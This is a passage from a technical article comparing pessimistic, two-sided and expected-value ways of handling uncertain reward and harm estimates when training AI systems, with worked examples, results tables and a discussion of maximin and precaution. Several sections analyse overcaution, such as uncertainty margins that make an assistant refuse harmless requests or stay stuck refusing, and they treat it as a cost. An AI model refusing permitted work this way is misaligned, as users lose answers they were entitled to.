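with one logarithm for each limit, where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the distance approaches zero, so the policy faces a stronger and stronger push away from the limit. At a distance of 0.05, the push is ten times as strong as at 0.5. Because the true distance is unknown, the method uses a lower confidence bound, which makes the push stronger when the judgments are noisy. It also restricts each update so that no more than half of the remaining distance can disappear at once. The reward estimates get no bonus, so this is pessimism about harm without optimism about reward, and the exploration comes from random changes to the policy.

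Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the policies stay within the limits and the final one is close to the best safe policy. The guarantee requires a great many judgments, and halving the remaining shortfall in reward takes up to 256 times as many.

They tested it on a language model with 3 billion parameters, of which they trained only 8. Simulated judges based on learned reward and harm models replaced human judges. The comparison method adjusts the penalty for harm during training, as Safe RLHF does.

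| | Safe exploration | Adjusted price of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| Policies over the harm limit during training | 0% | 43.5% |
| Smallest distance from the limit | +0.025 | −0.51 |

Under the stated settings, a full run of 300 updates would require about 157 million simulated judgments, far more than a developer could collect from people. Because learned models supplied the judgments, the safety guarantee would not cover any harm that the harm model fails to detect.

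The comparison method's policies that stayed within the limit averaged 2.86 for helpfulness, higher than the 2.74 that safe exploration reached. So if only paid evaluators see the intermediate policies, a developer may do better to train without safe exploration and then choose a policy that passes a separate safety test. Safe exploration is worth the loss in helpfulness when policies deal with real users or control real equipment while still learning.

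## The case for pessimism about both

A system that learns from a fixed dataset can't run trials, so the argument for raising estimates of uncertain rewards doesn't apply to it. Advocates of two-sided pessimism conclude that it should lower those estimates and raise its estimates of uncertain harms.

Their main argument is that the same action can have its reward overestimated and its harm underestimated. Suppose the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed. Then among 1,000 unfamiliar actions, about 160 have a reward estimate that is at least one standard deviation too high, about 160 have a harm estimate that is at least one standard deviation too low, and about 25 have both. These 25 look both rewarding and safe, so a policy that maximizes reward under a harm limit will tend to choose one of them. Correcting only one estimate leaves the other error in place,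 as in the sleeping-medicine example.

By contrast, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) raises only the harm estimates, assuming that the reward estimates rank the actions correctly. A single action with an overestimated reward can make that ranking wrong.

### Marking unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method (CPQ) for datasets that mix safe and unsafe behavior. The obvious approach to such data is to limit harm and also keep the new policy close to the old ones. But if half the data come from a policy that broke the limit, staying close to the data means copying some unsafe actions. Discarding that half would solve this problem, but it would also remove many of the most rewarding actions. CPQ instead keeps all the data and works in three steps:

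1. It trains a network to compress each recorded action into a short code, and treats an action as unfamiliar if its code is far from the usual range. It then pushes the harm estimates of unfamiliar actions above the limit, aiming for 1.5 times the limit. Recorded outcomes keep the harm estimates of familiar actions realistic.
2. It learns the total future reward of each action, but counts the reward that follows the next action as zero if that action's estimated harm is over the limit. Rewards in this setting can't be negative, so zero is the lowest possible value.
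3. It trains the policy to maximize estimated reward, again counting the reward of any action over the limit as zero.

Suppose the limit on harm is 30. A familiar action has an estimated reward of 100 and an estimated harm of 25, and an unfamiliar one has a reward of 140 and a harm of 10. By these estimates, the unfamiliar action is better on both counts. CPQ raises its estimated harm to 45. Because this exceeds the limit, CPQ also reduces its estimated reward to zero and chooses the familiar action. Judging the action unfamiliar therefore leads to pessimism about both its harm and its reward.

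The method can't simply apply Conservative Q-Learning in reverse, by raising the estimated harm of everything the policy does, because that would also penalize familiar, safe actions. The raised estimates are also hard to use as a penalty on reward. Xu, Zhan and Zhu tried subtracting λ times the raised harm from the reward, and it worked badly. The increase spreads to familiar actions that resemble the unfamiliar ones. In a pass-or-fail test, this matters only if the increase pushes a familiar action over the limit, but any increase makes the penalty larger.

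The researchers tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with a limit on the force at the joints to protect the motors. Each dataset had two million samples, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the methods that combined a harm limit with closeness to the data. Sometimes it was overcautious, like a language model that over-refuses, and its harm was well below the limit. The researchers attribute this to CPQ wrongly flagging familiar actions as unfamiliar.

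### Lowering reward and raising harm separately

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, adjust the reward and harm estimates separately. They argue that raising harm estimates isn't enough, because the estimates for some unfamiliar actions may still be poor, and a high reward estimate could still lead the policy to choose those actions. Lowering the reward estimates as well gives a second layer of protection.

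The FASP method first gives each recorded action a risk score, which is the highest discounted harm in the steps that follow it. A car heading for a wall causes no harm until it hits, but its risk score rises several steps earlier. FASP then trains a network to generate additional actions, including ones unlike any in the data, and flags those that are unsafe or unfamiliar. In training, it keeps the average harm estimate of the flagged actions above a floor and their average reward estimate below a ceiling.

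The ceiling has to be low enough to cancel any reward that an unsafe action earns before the harm occurs. If rewards per step lie between r_min and r_max, future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, and harm occurs within H steps, the condition is

ceiling < r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the ceiling is about −0.11 if harm occurs within 10 steps and −1.73 if it can take 100 steps. Delayed harms therefore need a larger penalty. The proof applies the ceiling to every unsafe situation, but training enforces it only on average, so some unsafe actions can still have high reward estimates.

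The table shows average results on nine simulated tasks, with reward and harm rescaled so that the harm limit is 1. FISOR enforces a hard limit, and the Constrained Decision Transformer predicts actions from a desired level of reward and harm.

| Method | Reward | Harm | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASP | 0.72 | 0.08 | 9 |
| FISOR | 0.48 | 0.25 | 8 |
| Imitation of safe data only | 0.56 | 0.81 | 7 |
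| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.74 | 1.11 | 5 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 2.70 | 5 |

On seven of the nine tasks, FASP also earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. CPQ's average harm is misleading because one task, with a hopping robot, contributed more than half of the total. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

Tao and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the risk score looks. Each cell gives reward, then harm.

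| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Looking one step ahead exceeded the harm limit on all three tasks, while looking 32 steps ahead left the AntVelocity robot with no reward. The best number of steps differs by task. On CarCircle, looking 14 steps ahead instead of 6 cut the reward by a third and reduced harm that was already within the limit.

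Another experiment used only part of the training data for a driving simulator. With a quarter of the data, a policy trained to imitate safe behavior exceeded the limit, while FASP stayed within it. But no experiment removed just the reward penalty or just the harm penalty. Besides its separate penalties, FASP differs from CPQ in its risk score and generated actions, so the results don't show how much pessimism about both reward and harm contributed.

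Pessimism about both reward and harm can also produce the safe starting policy that safe exploration requires. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports training such a policy for a physical robot from a fixed dataset, applying a penalty for model uncertainty to both reward and harm. The robot then improved on this policy through its own trials while staying within the harm limit. During those trials, the algorithm added a reward for exploring, so it was optimistic about reward once it could gather evidence. Stronger pessimism during learning made the robot more reliably safe but lowered its performance.

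### The closest head-to-head test

A fair comparison would train the same system with each kind of pessimism and change nothing else. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) come closest in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained simulated robots under one set of physical conditions and tested them under others. In one of the six tasks, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Training used pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the tests used nine other masses from 0.05 to 0.8. Each task had three training variants and nine held-out ones (ten for a four-legged robot), and the results are averaged over five training runs.

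The robot always acted under the standard conditions, but the simulator also calculated where each action would have led in the training variants. Pessimism about reward meant using the variant with the lowest future reward, and pessimism about harm meant using the one with the highest future harm. The researchers added these rules to two established learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. In the table, return is the total reward in an episode, out of a possible 1,000, and excess is how far average harm exceeded the limit.

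| Pessimism about | D4PG return | D4PG excess | DMPO return | DMPO excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 ± 93 | 0.18 ± 0.053 | 599 ± 73 | 0.19 ± 0.049 |
| Reward only | 708 ± 65 | 0.17 ± 0.046 | 686 ± 87 | 0.19 ± 0.036 |
| Harm only | 684 ± 84 | 0.11 ± 0.050 | 674 ± 81 | 0.12 ± 0.036 |
| Both | 734 ± 78 | 0.10 ± 0.049 | 752 ± 57 | 0.10 ± 0.040 |

Pessimism about both reward and harm came first in every column. Lowering reward estimates led to higher reward because the tests took place under altered conditions, and a policy that plans for the worst training variant is better prepared for them.

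The two kinds of pessimism had different effects. Adding pessimism about harm reduced the excess by 0.07 to 0.09, whether or not the robot was also pessimistic about reward. Then adding pessimism about reward reduced the excess by only another 0.01 or 0.02, but raised the return by 50 points for D4PG and 78 for DMPO. These gains in return are uncertain because the error ranges for "harm only" and "both" overlap for each algorithm. For D4PG, the ranges for "neither" and "both" also overlap, for return as well as excess.

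A fifth version, tried only with D4PG, averaged the reward over the training variants and took the worst case only for harm. It had a return of 723 ± 84 and an excess of 0.12 ± 0.038. The "harm only" robot had estimated its reward from the standard conditions alone, so averaging over the variants raised the return by 39 points, and taking the worst case instead added only 11 more. These results suggest that most of the benefit on the reward side came from considering more possibilities rather than from pessimism about them. But the averaging version tended to do worse than full pessimism when the physical conditions changed a lot.

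None of the versions was reliably safe. The harm limit was 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks, so an average excess of 0.10 is large. Some tests were also far outside the training range. For example, one walking robot was trained with torso lengths of 0.30 to 0.34 and tested with lengths of 0.42 to 0.57. In a task that varied a walking robot's thigh length, however, both versions with pessimism about harm stayed far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues describe as possibly overly conservative.

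This experiment supports two-sided pessimism about learned objectives only by analogy, because the uncertainty it tested was about physics. The simulator measured reward and harm correctly, and only the results of the robots' actions were uncertain. With a chat assistant, the reply is known, and the uncertainty is about whether the reward and harm models have scored it correctly. Designers also can't list in advance the ways a harm model might score a reply wrongly as easily as they can list plausible pole masses.

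### How to divide the caution

If both estimates need correcting, a designer has to decide how much to correct each one. The price form gives a precise answer in a simple case. Suppose several replies are equally good and equally harmful, and the system picks the one with the highest score r − λc. Let e_r and e_c be the errors in a reply's reward and harm estimates, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_c. The error in the combined score is

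e = e_r − λe_c,

and if the errors are independent and normally distributed, its variance is σ_r² + λ²σ_c². Selection favors a large e, whichever of its two parts is responsible. For a given e, the expected part that comes from reward is

e × σ_r²/(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²),

and the rest comes from harm. The winner's overestimate therefore splits between reward and harm in the ratio σ_r² to λ²σ_c².

The next table applies this to a choice among ten replies with σ_r = 2 and σ_c = 1. The winner's combined score is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high.

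| λ | Total overestimate | Share from reward | Reward too high by | Harm too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 80% | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 50% | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 20% | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The reward model is equally unreliable in all three rows, but its share of the overestimate falls from 80% to 20% as λ, the weight on harm, rises. Advocates of reward-side pessimism are therefore right about where to focus when λ is small, and advocates of harm-side pessimism are right when it is large. If training adjusts λ, the right way to divide pessimism between reward and harm changes during training. When harm is well below the limit and λ falls to zero, the whole overestimate comes from reward.

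Two-sided methods often correct each estimate by the same number of standard deviations, which divides the total correction between reward and harm in the ratio σ_r to λσ_c. In this example, reward would get 67% of the correction at λ = 1 and 33% at λ = 4. This split is too even, because the noisier part of the score accounts for a larger share of the selection error than it gets of the correction.

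If the replies differ in true quality, the ratio stays the same as long as the true scores are also normally distributed and independent of the errors, but the total overestimate is fewer standard deviations of the error. But like any penalty for uncertainty, a margin changes the choice only when some replies are more uncertain than others.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Separate margins can add up to more than the uncertainty in the combined score. Lowering the reward by σ_r and raising the harm by σ_c reduces r − λc by

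σ_r + λσ_c.

The standard deviation of the combined score is

√(σ_r² + λ²σ_c² − 2λρσ_rσ_c),

where ρ is the correlation between the reward error and the harm error. With σ_r = 2, σ_c = 1 and λ = 2, the separate margins add up to 4 whatever the correlation is, but the actual standard deviation varies:

| Correlation ρ | Separate margins | Standard deviation of combined score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 4 |
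| 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

A negative correlation between the errors means that when the reward estimate is too high, the harm estimate tends to be too low. Advocates of two-sided pessimism worry about this case, and at ρ = −1 the separate margins are exactly right. If the errors are independent, the separate margins overstate the uncertainty by 41%. At ρ = 1, the errors cancel in the combined score, so no margin is needed.

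The correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, could plausibly be positive or negative. A reassuring tone might make a reply look both more helpful and less harmful than it is, a negative correlation. A technical style might make a harmless reply look both more helpful and more dangerous than it is, a positive one. Reward and harm models are also often trained on the same data. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, trained both on one dataset, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. An unusual reply will then be unfamiliar to both models, so both errors are likely to be large. But if the directions of those errors are unrelated, ρ is still zero.

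There is some indirect evidence that errors in learned reward and harm are negatively correlated when an AI judge supplies the labels. In the experiment on the price of harm, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were positively correlated. If this partly reflects a general impression of each reply, models trained on such labels would tend to overrate reward and underrate harm for the same replies.

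A designer can estimate the combined uncertainty directly by training several pairs of models, each pair on its own random sample of the data. Suppose three pairs score a reply 4, 6 and 8 for reward and 1, 2 and 3 for harm. At λ = 2, separate margins of one standard deviation for reward and harm would lower the combined score by 3.3. But the combined score is 2 for every pair, because the differences in reward and harm cancel out. This method works only if the two models in a pair share their data, because pairing them at random would hide the correlation between reward and harm scores.

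Double counting can turn an answer into a refusal. Suppose λ is 2, an answer has a reward of 6 ± 2 and a harm of 1 ± 1, and a refusal has a reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and a harm of 0.2 ± 0.1. Before any adjustment, the answer scores 4.0 and the refusal 0.6. Separate margins reduce these scores to 0 and 0.3, so the system refuses. If the errors are independent and the designer instead subtracts the standard deviation of the combined score, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and the system answers.

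When a harm limit applies to each reply, the two margins act separately and don't add up in this way. But methods such as Safe RLHF start from a limit and then train the policy on a combined score, which is reward minus harm weighted by λ. A designer using such a method could apply an upper bound on harm when updating λ, and a margin based on the standard deviation of the combined score when updating the policy.

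### One worst world or two

The same problem arises when the uncertainty is about how the world works. Mankowitz and colleagues search separately for the worst conditions for reward and for harm, and these may be incompatible. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) point out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the sum of the two worst-case values may then not be the policy's value in any single world. They also criticize the training method of Mankowitz and colleagues, which estimates the worst cases but then updates the policy in the ordinary way, which may not improve it in those cases.

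Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a small example, which we can restate in terms of a machine. The machine earns one unit of reward for each step that it runs, and it must also spend enough time in maintenance. An attempt to enter maintenance succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and the machine starts running again one step later. Each step counts half as much as the one before. The worst case for reward is a 75% success rate, because the machine stops more often, and the worst case for maintenance is 25%. If the machine tries to enter maintenance whenever it is running, the totals are:

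| Success rate | Reward | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Worst case for each | 1.45 | 0.22 |

Both figures in the last row are valid guarantees, and a designer who sets a minimum for maintenance can rely on both. But if maintenance is worth two units of reward, adding the two worst cases gives a total of 1.90, which understates the policy's value under both of the real possibilities (2.22 and 2.55).

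Ma and colleagues use the example to show that a limit and a penalty can lead to different policies when reward and harm each have their own worst case. With a minimum of 0.1 for maintenance, the best policy attempts maintenance about 42% of the time. That policy is never the best under a penalty, whatever its size, because either never attempting maintenance or always attempting it scores higher. The paper reports a gap of 21/22 between the best values of the two forms, but that figure is for a minimum of 1, which no policy can reach. With a minimum of 0.1, the gap is about 0.03, so the two forms differ only slightly here.

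In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) start with separate worst worlds for reward and harm, but observe that reward and harm come from the same events. They suggest using a single world for both, either the worst for reward or the worst for harm, depending on the designer's priorities. A third option is the world with the lowest combined score. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) compares all three options with a method that uses the expected world. The table gives the average reward minus 500 times any harm over the limit, from 20 training runs. Higher scores are better.

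| Test | Expected world | Worst for reward | Worst for harm | Worst combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an inventory | −3,977 | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 |
| Navigation 1A | −134 | −4,826 | −200 | −191 |
| Navigation 1B | −124 | −4,751 | −735 | −274 |
| Navigation 2A | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,682 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 |

The best choice depends on the task. Planning for the worst combined score worked best in the inventory task, planning for the worst harm worked best in the second navigation task, and planning for the expected world worked best in the first. Bossens explains the second navigation result by saying that avoiding harm was harder there than reaching the goal. In the first navigation task, none of the three worst-case methods found a way to the goal. The two that planned for the worst harm or the worst combined score stayed within the harm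 limit, but like an assistant that refuses every request, they avoided harm without completing the task.

Bossens also tested a version that starts from the expected world and gradually makes it worse for the combined score. It ranked first in both tests of the first navigation task, with −77 and −72, and second in the other three tests. It probably did better in the first task because it could learn a route to the goal before facing the worst conditions.

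## The case for expected values without pessimism

Advocates of expected-value treatment argue that a designer should decide how good or bad each outcome would be, then choose the action with the best average outcome. If harm is much worse than a missed benefit, the designer should give harm a large negative value. Uncertainty then matters only if it changes the average, whereas pessimism and optimism both adjust a score because it is uncertain.

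### A cut-off for answering

Suppose a harmless answer is worth B, a harmful one costs H, and a refusal is worth zero. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of answering is

(1 − p)B − pH.

The system should answer when this is above zero, which means when

p < B/(B + H).

The cut-off is 50% if harm is exactly as bad as a harmless answer is good, 10% if it is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

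The designer may also be unsure about p. If two equally credible harm models put p at 0% and 1%, answering is worth B under the first and 0.99B − 0.01H under the second. The average is 0.995B − 0.005H, the same as when p is known to be 0.5%. This holds for any spread of estimates because the value of answering is linear in p, so its average depends only on the mean of p.

Now let H = 99B, and suppose the harm model estimates p at 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6%. The estimate is below the 1% cut-off, so the system answers. If the designer adds a margin of one standard deviation, the estimate rises to 1.1% and the system refuses. If the estimates are right on average, answering 10,000 such requests would produce about 9,950 harmless answers and 50 harmful ones, for benefits of 9,950B and losses of 4,950B. The margin prevents the 50 harms but also blocks the 9,950 harmless answers, a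 result the designer already judged worse than answering by setting H at 99B.

### Counting the same caution twice

Critics therefore say that a margin counts the same caution twice. The weight on harm already reflects how much worse harm is than a missed benefit, and the margin acts as a second, hidden increase in that weight. The next table shows how large the increase is when the cut-off is 1% and the margin is one standard deviation.

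| Standard deviation of estimate | Highest estimate that passes | Price of harm this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 110B |
| 0.3% | 0.7% | 142B |
| 0.6% | 0.4% | 249B |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 999B |

The harm is equally bad in every row, but the system acts as if it were nine times worse in the last row than in the first. If the standard deviation is above 1%, the system refuses regardless of the estimate.

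Regulators have faced the same complaint for decades. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser describe government agencies choosing between two sets of assumptions about a substance, one giving a cancer risk of 1 per 100,000 people and the other 1 per 10,000. Most agencies, they write, would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. If the lower figure has a 90% chance of being right, the expected risk is 1.9 per 100,000, and the agency's figure is more than five times that. The agency would then treat this substance as more dangerous than one with a well-measured risk of 5 per 100,000, even though the expected risk of the other substance is higher.

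The Mercatus Center (2012), a research centre that studies regulation, argues for assessing a risk separately from deciding what to do about it. Otherwise, policy choices end up inside figures that look purely scientific. By the same reasoning, a harm model should estimate how likely harm is, and people should decide separately how much harm to accept.

A pessimist can answer that the margin corrects harm estimates that are too low, and has nothing to do with how bad harm is. This is a fair answer if the estimates are too low on average, as they will be after a policy has searched for replies with low harm scores (the optimizer's curse). Advocates of expected values agree that such estimates need correcting, but propose a different correction.

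### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Their correction is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the designer would have expected before seeing the score. Smith and Winkler call it "disciplined skepticism". If the errors and the true values are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + w(x − m), where w = v/(v + σ²).

Here x is the score, σ is the standard deviation of its error, m is the average true value for replies of this kind, and v is the variance of those true values. The weight w is close to 1 for a precise score, which changes little, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which ends up near m.

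The corrected estimate is the average true value of all replies with this score and amount of noise. Choosing a reply because of its score provides no further information about it, so on average the chosen reply is worth its corrected estimate. The optimizer's curse therefore disappears without a margin if the prior and the noise estimates are right. The designer doesn't have to guess the prior unaided, because Smith and Winkler's hierarchical version estimates it from the whole set of options.

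Whether shrinkage looks like pessimism depends on the prior. In the next table, the error and the true values have the same standard deviation (2 for reward and 1 for harm), so w is 0.5 and each score moves halfway to the prior mean.

| Score | Prior mean | After shrinkage | With a one-deviation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward of 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Harm of 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
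| Harm of 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Shrinkage and pessimism give the same result here when the designer expects little reward or a lot of harm, but shrinkage moves the score in the opposite direction from pessimism when the designer expects high reward or low harm. For example, with a harm limit of 3, answers about cooking and about explosives could both get a harm score of 2.5. Shrinkage would permit the cooking answer and block the explosives answer, while the margin would block both.

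In the sleeping-medicine example, suppose rewards average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, true harms have a standard deviation of 1, and the ± figures describe errors in the raw scores. If harm averages 2 for replies on this topic, every reply is within the limit after shrinkage. The oddly formatted answer's reward falls from 8.0 to 5.6, and the specific answer wins with 6.8, as it did under reward-side pessimism. If harm averages 4, both of those answers exceed the limit, and the long, flattering answer wins, as it did under harm-side pessimism. The same method can therefore give either result, depending on how harmful the designer believes replies on the topic are on average.

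Shrinkage also makes refusals less likely to perpetuate themselves. The pessimistic assistant that had given 20 harmless answers was stuck refusing because its upper bound on the probability of harm was about 14%, above its 5% limit. A Bayesian assistant that began by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely would have a mean estimate of 1/22, or about 4.5%, after the same answers. That is below the limit, so it would keep answering, and each answer would provide more evidence.

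### Learning from a fixed dataset without a penalty

The mathematical case for pessimism is strongest in offline learning, but a Bayesian method can get a similar guarantee there without a penalty. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) describes an algorithm that starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it with the dataset. The algorithm then repeatedly draws one environment from the updated distribution and makes the actions that do well in it somewhat more likely. Predictions are similar across draws for actions that are common in the data and vary for the rest. An unfamiliar action that looks excellent in one draw may look poor in the next, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same error.

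The proof is easiest to follow in a simpler version, which draws one environment and uses the best policy for it. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π̂ the one the algorithm chooses. Let V be a policy's true value and L a lower confidence bound on it. Then

E[V(π*) − V(π̂)] = E[V(π*) − L(π*)] + E[L(π̂) − V(π̂)] ≤ E[V(π*) − L(π*)].

The first step holds because, given the data, the true environment and the drawn one have the same probability distribution, so L(π*) and L(π̂) have the same average. The second holds because a lower bound is at most the true value, apart from a small chance of failure. The expected loss is therefore at most the average amount by which the bound understates the best policy's value. This amount also limits the loss from picking the policy with the highest lower bound, but here the algorithm never has to calculate L, which is used only in the proof.

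In exchange, the designer gives up worst-case protection. The guarantee is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the algorithm may do badly in one the prior treats as very unlikely. The guarantee also covers only reward. To enforce a harm limit, the designer would need a further safeguard, because a dangerous action may look harmless in the environment the algorithm draws.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows how pessimism can reduce reward. Its simplest test has two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The dataset covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the learner choose this arm on every pull. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the second arm and then keeps whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic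 learner when the second arm is worse, and much better when the second arm is better.

To see why, suppose the second arm pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. Ten trial pulls will usually reveal which. They lose about 3 payouts if the arm is bad and lead to a gain of about 30 if it is good, so trying the arm is worth about 13 payouts on average. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general rule, which is to explore when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the action's expected loss. If the second arm might injure someone, the expected loss could be high enough to rule out even one pull.

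Ni and colleagues also built a full algorithm, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 datasets, mostly from simulated robots. They then added increasingly strong penalties for uncertainty. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, first set (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, second set (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
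| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because the researchers tuned the other settings for that version. Results on some datasets also differ greatly from the averages. On one hopping-robot dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY's average scores were lower than those of the best pessimistic methods, at 80.1 against 83.6 on the first set and 64.7 against 73.3 on the second. It did best where the data were poor or varied, and worst where they covered only a narrow range of competent behaviour.

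NEUBAY also takes uncertainty into account. It learns from imagined sequences of actions, and ends a sequence when its models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the real data. When the researchers made it end sequences much earlier, it badly overestimated future rewards and its average on the first set fell to 22.5.

The closest result for language models is in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, where Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that training on unadjusted reward estimates works well if the objective includes a KL penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under such a penalty makes any reply at most e^η times as likely as the starting model does, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Data that cover the starting model's replies therefore cover every policy that training could sensibly choose, so the optimizer has no unexplored region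 to exploit. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. Earlier work achieved the same rate using pessimism.

The guarantee requires far more data as η grows. At η = 1, the policy can make a reply up to 2.7 times as likely as it was under the starting model. At η = 5, the limit is about 148 times, but the guarantee requires about 15,000 times as many comparisons as at η = 1. The proof also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward function. The result therefore supports using unadjusted estimates when training stays close to the starting model. This fits the earlier finding that a pessimistic reward model had much the same effect as a KL penalty on a summarization task.

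### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Philosophers and economists have argued about the same choice more generally. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls argued that people would use this rule to choose the principles of a just society if they didn't know what place they would have in it.

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with an example. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of the first choice is a poor job, and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the job in Chicago. Harsanyi objects that this makes the decision depend entirely on an unlikely event, however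 unlikely it is. The B/(B + H) rule takes the probability into account. If dying is a million times as bad as the better job is good, the flight is worth taking when the chance of a fatal crash is below about one in a million.

Harsanyi adds that maximin leads to reasonable decisions only where it does about as well as maximizing expected utility. His objection applies directly to methods that use the worst score in an ensemble or the most alarming plausible theory. A confidence bound is less extreme because it falls as the bad outcome becomes less likely, but it falls slowly. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an answer is certain to cause harm, and otherwise it is certain to be harmless. The mean probability of harm is 0.01% and the standard deviation is about 1%, so the mean plus one standard deviation is about 1.01%. A system that refuses when this bound exceeds 1% would refuse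 to answer, even though the mean is only a hundredth of the cut-off.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticizes a related idea, the strong precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein argues that doing nothing also creates risks, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. The principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks and overlook others. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find such a bias at the US Food and Drug Administration, which they say gives too much weight to the risk of approving bad drugs relative to the risk of holding back good ones. A designer who raises the estimated harm of answering but treats the harm of refusing as zero is open to the same criticism.

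The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more limited principle in 2006. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists its four conditions for using maximin:

- The decision-makers can't estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
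- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example of the principle is buying insurance. Most requests to a chat assistant fail the second condition, because the user cares a lot about getting an answer. A request for help with making a pathogen more contagious might meet all four conditions. So Gardiner's principle can justify strong pessimism about harm, but only for a narrow class of requests, and only if refusing is an acceptable outcome.

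Caution doesn't always settle what to do. The same encyclopedia describes a dying lake that might recover if someone adds iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, while the worst outcome of treatment is −17 (the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too). Minimizing the greatest possible regret favors treatment, because leaving the lake untreated when treatment would have saved it means a regret of 7, while pointless treatment means a regret of 5. Maximizing expected value favors treatment if its chance of saving the lake is above 5/12, or about 42%. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures precaution.

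Sunstein later moved somewhat closer to Gardiner's position. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. The two sides therefore disagree more about how common extreme cases are than about how to handle them.

### If the prior is wrong

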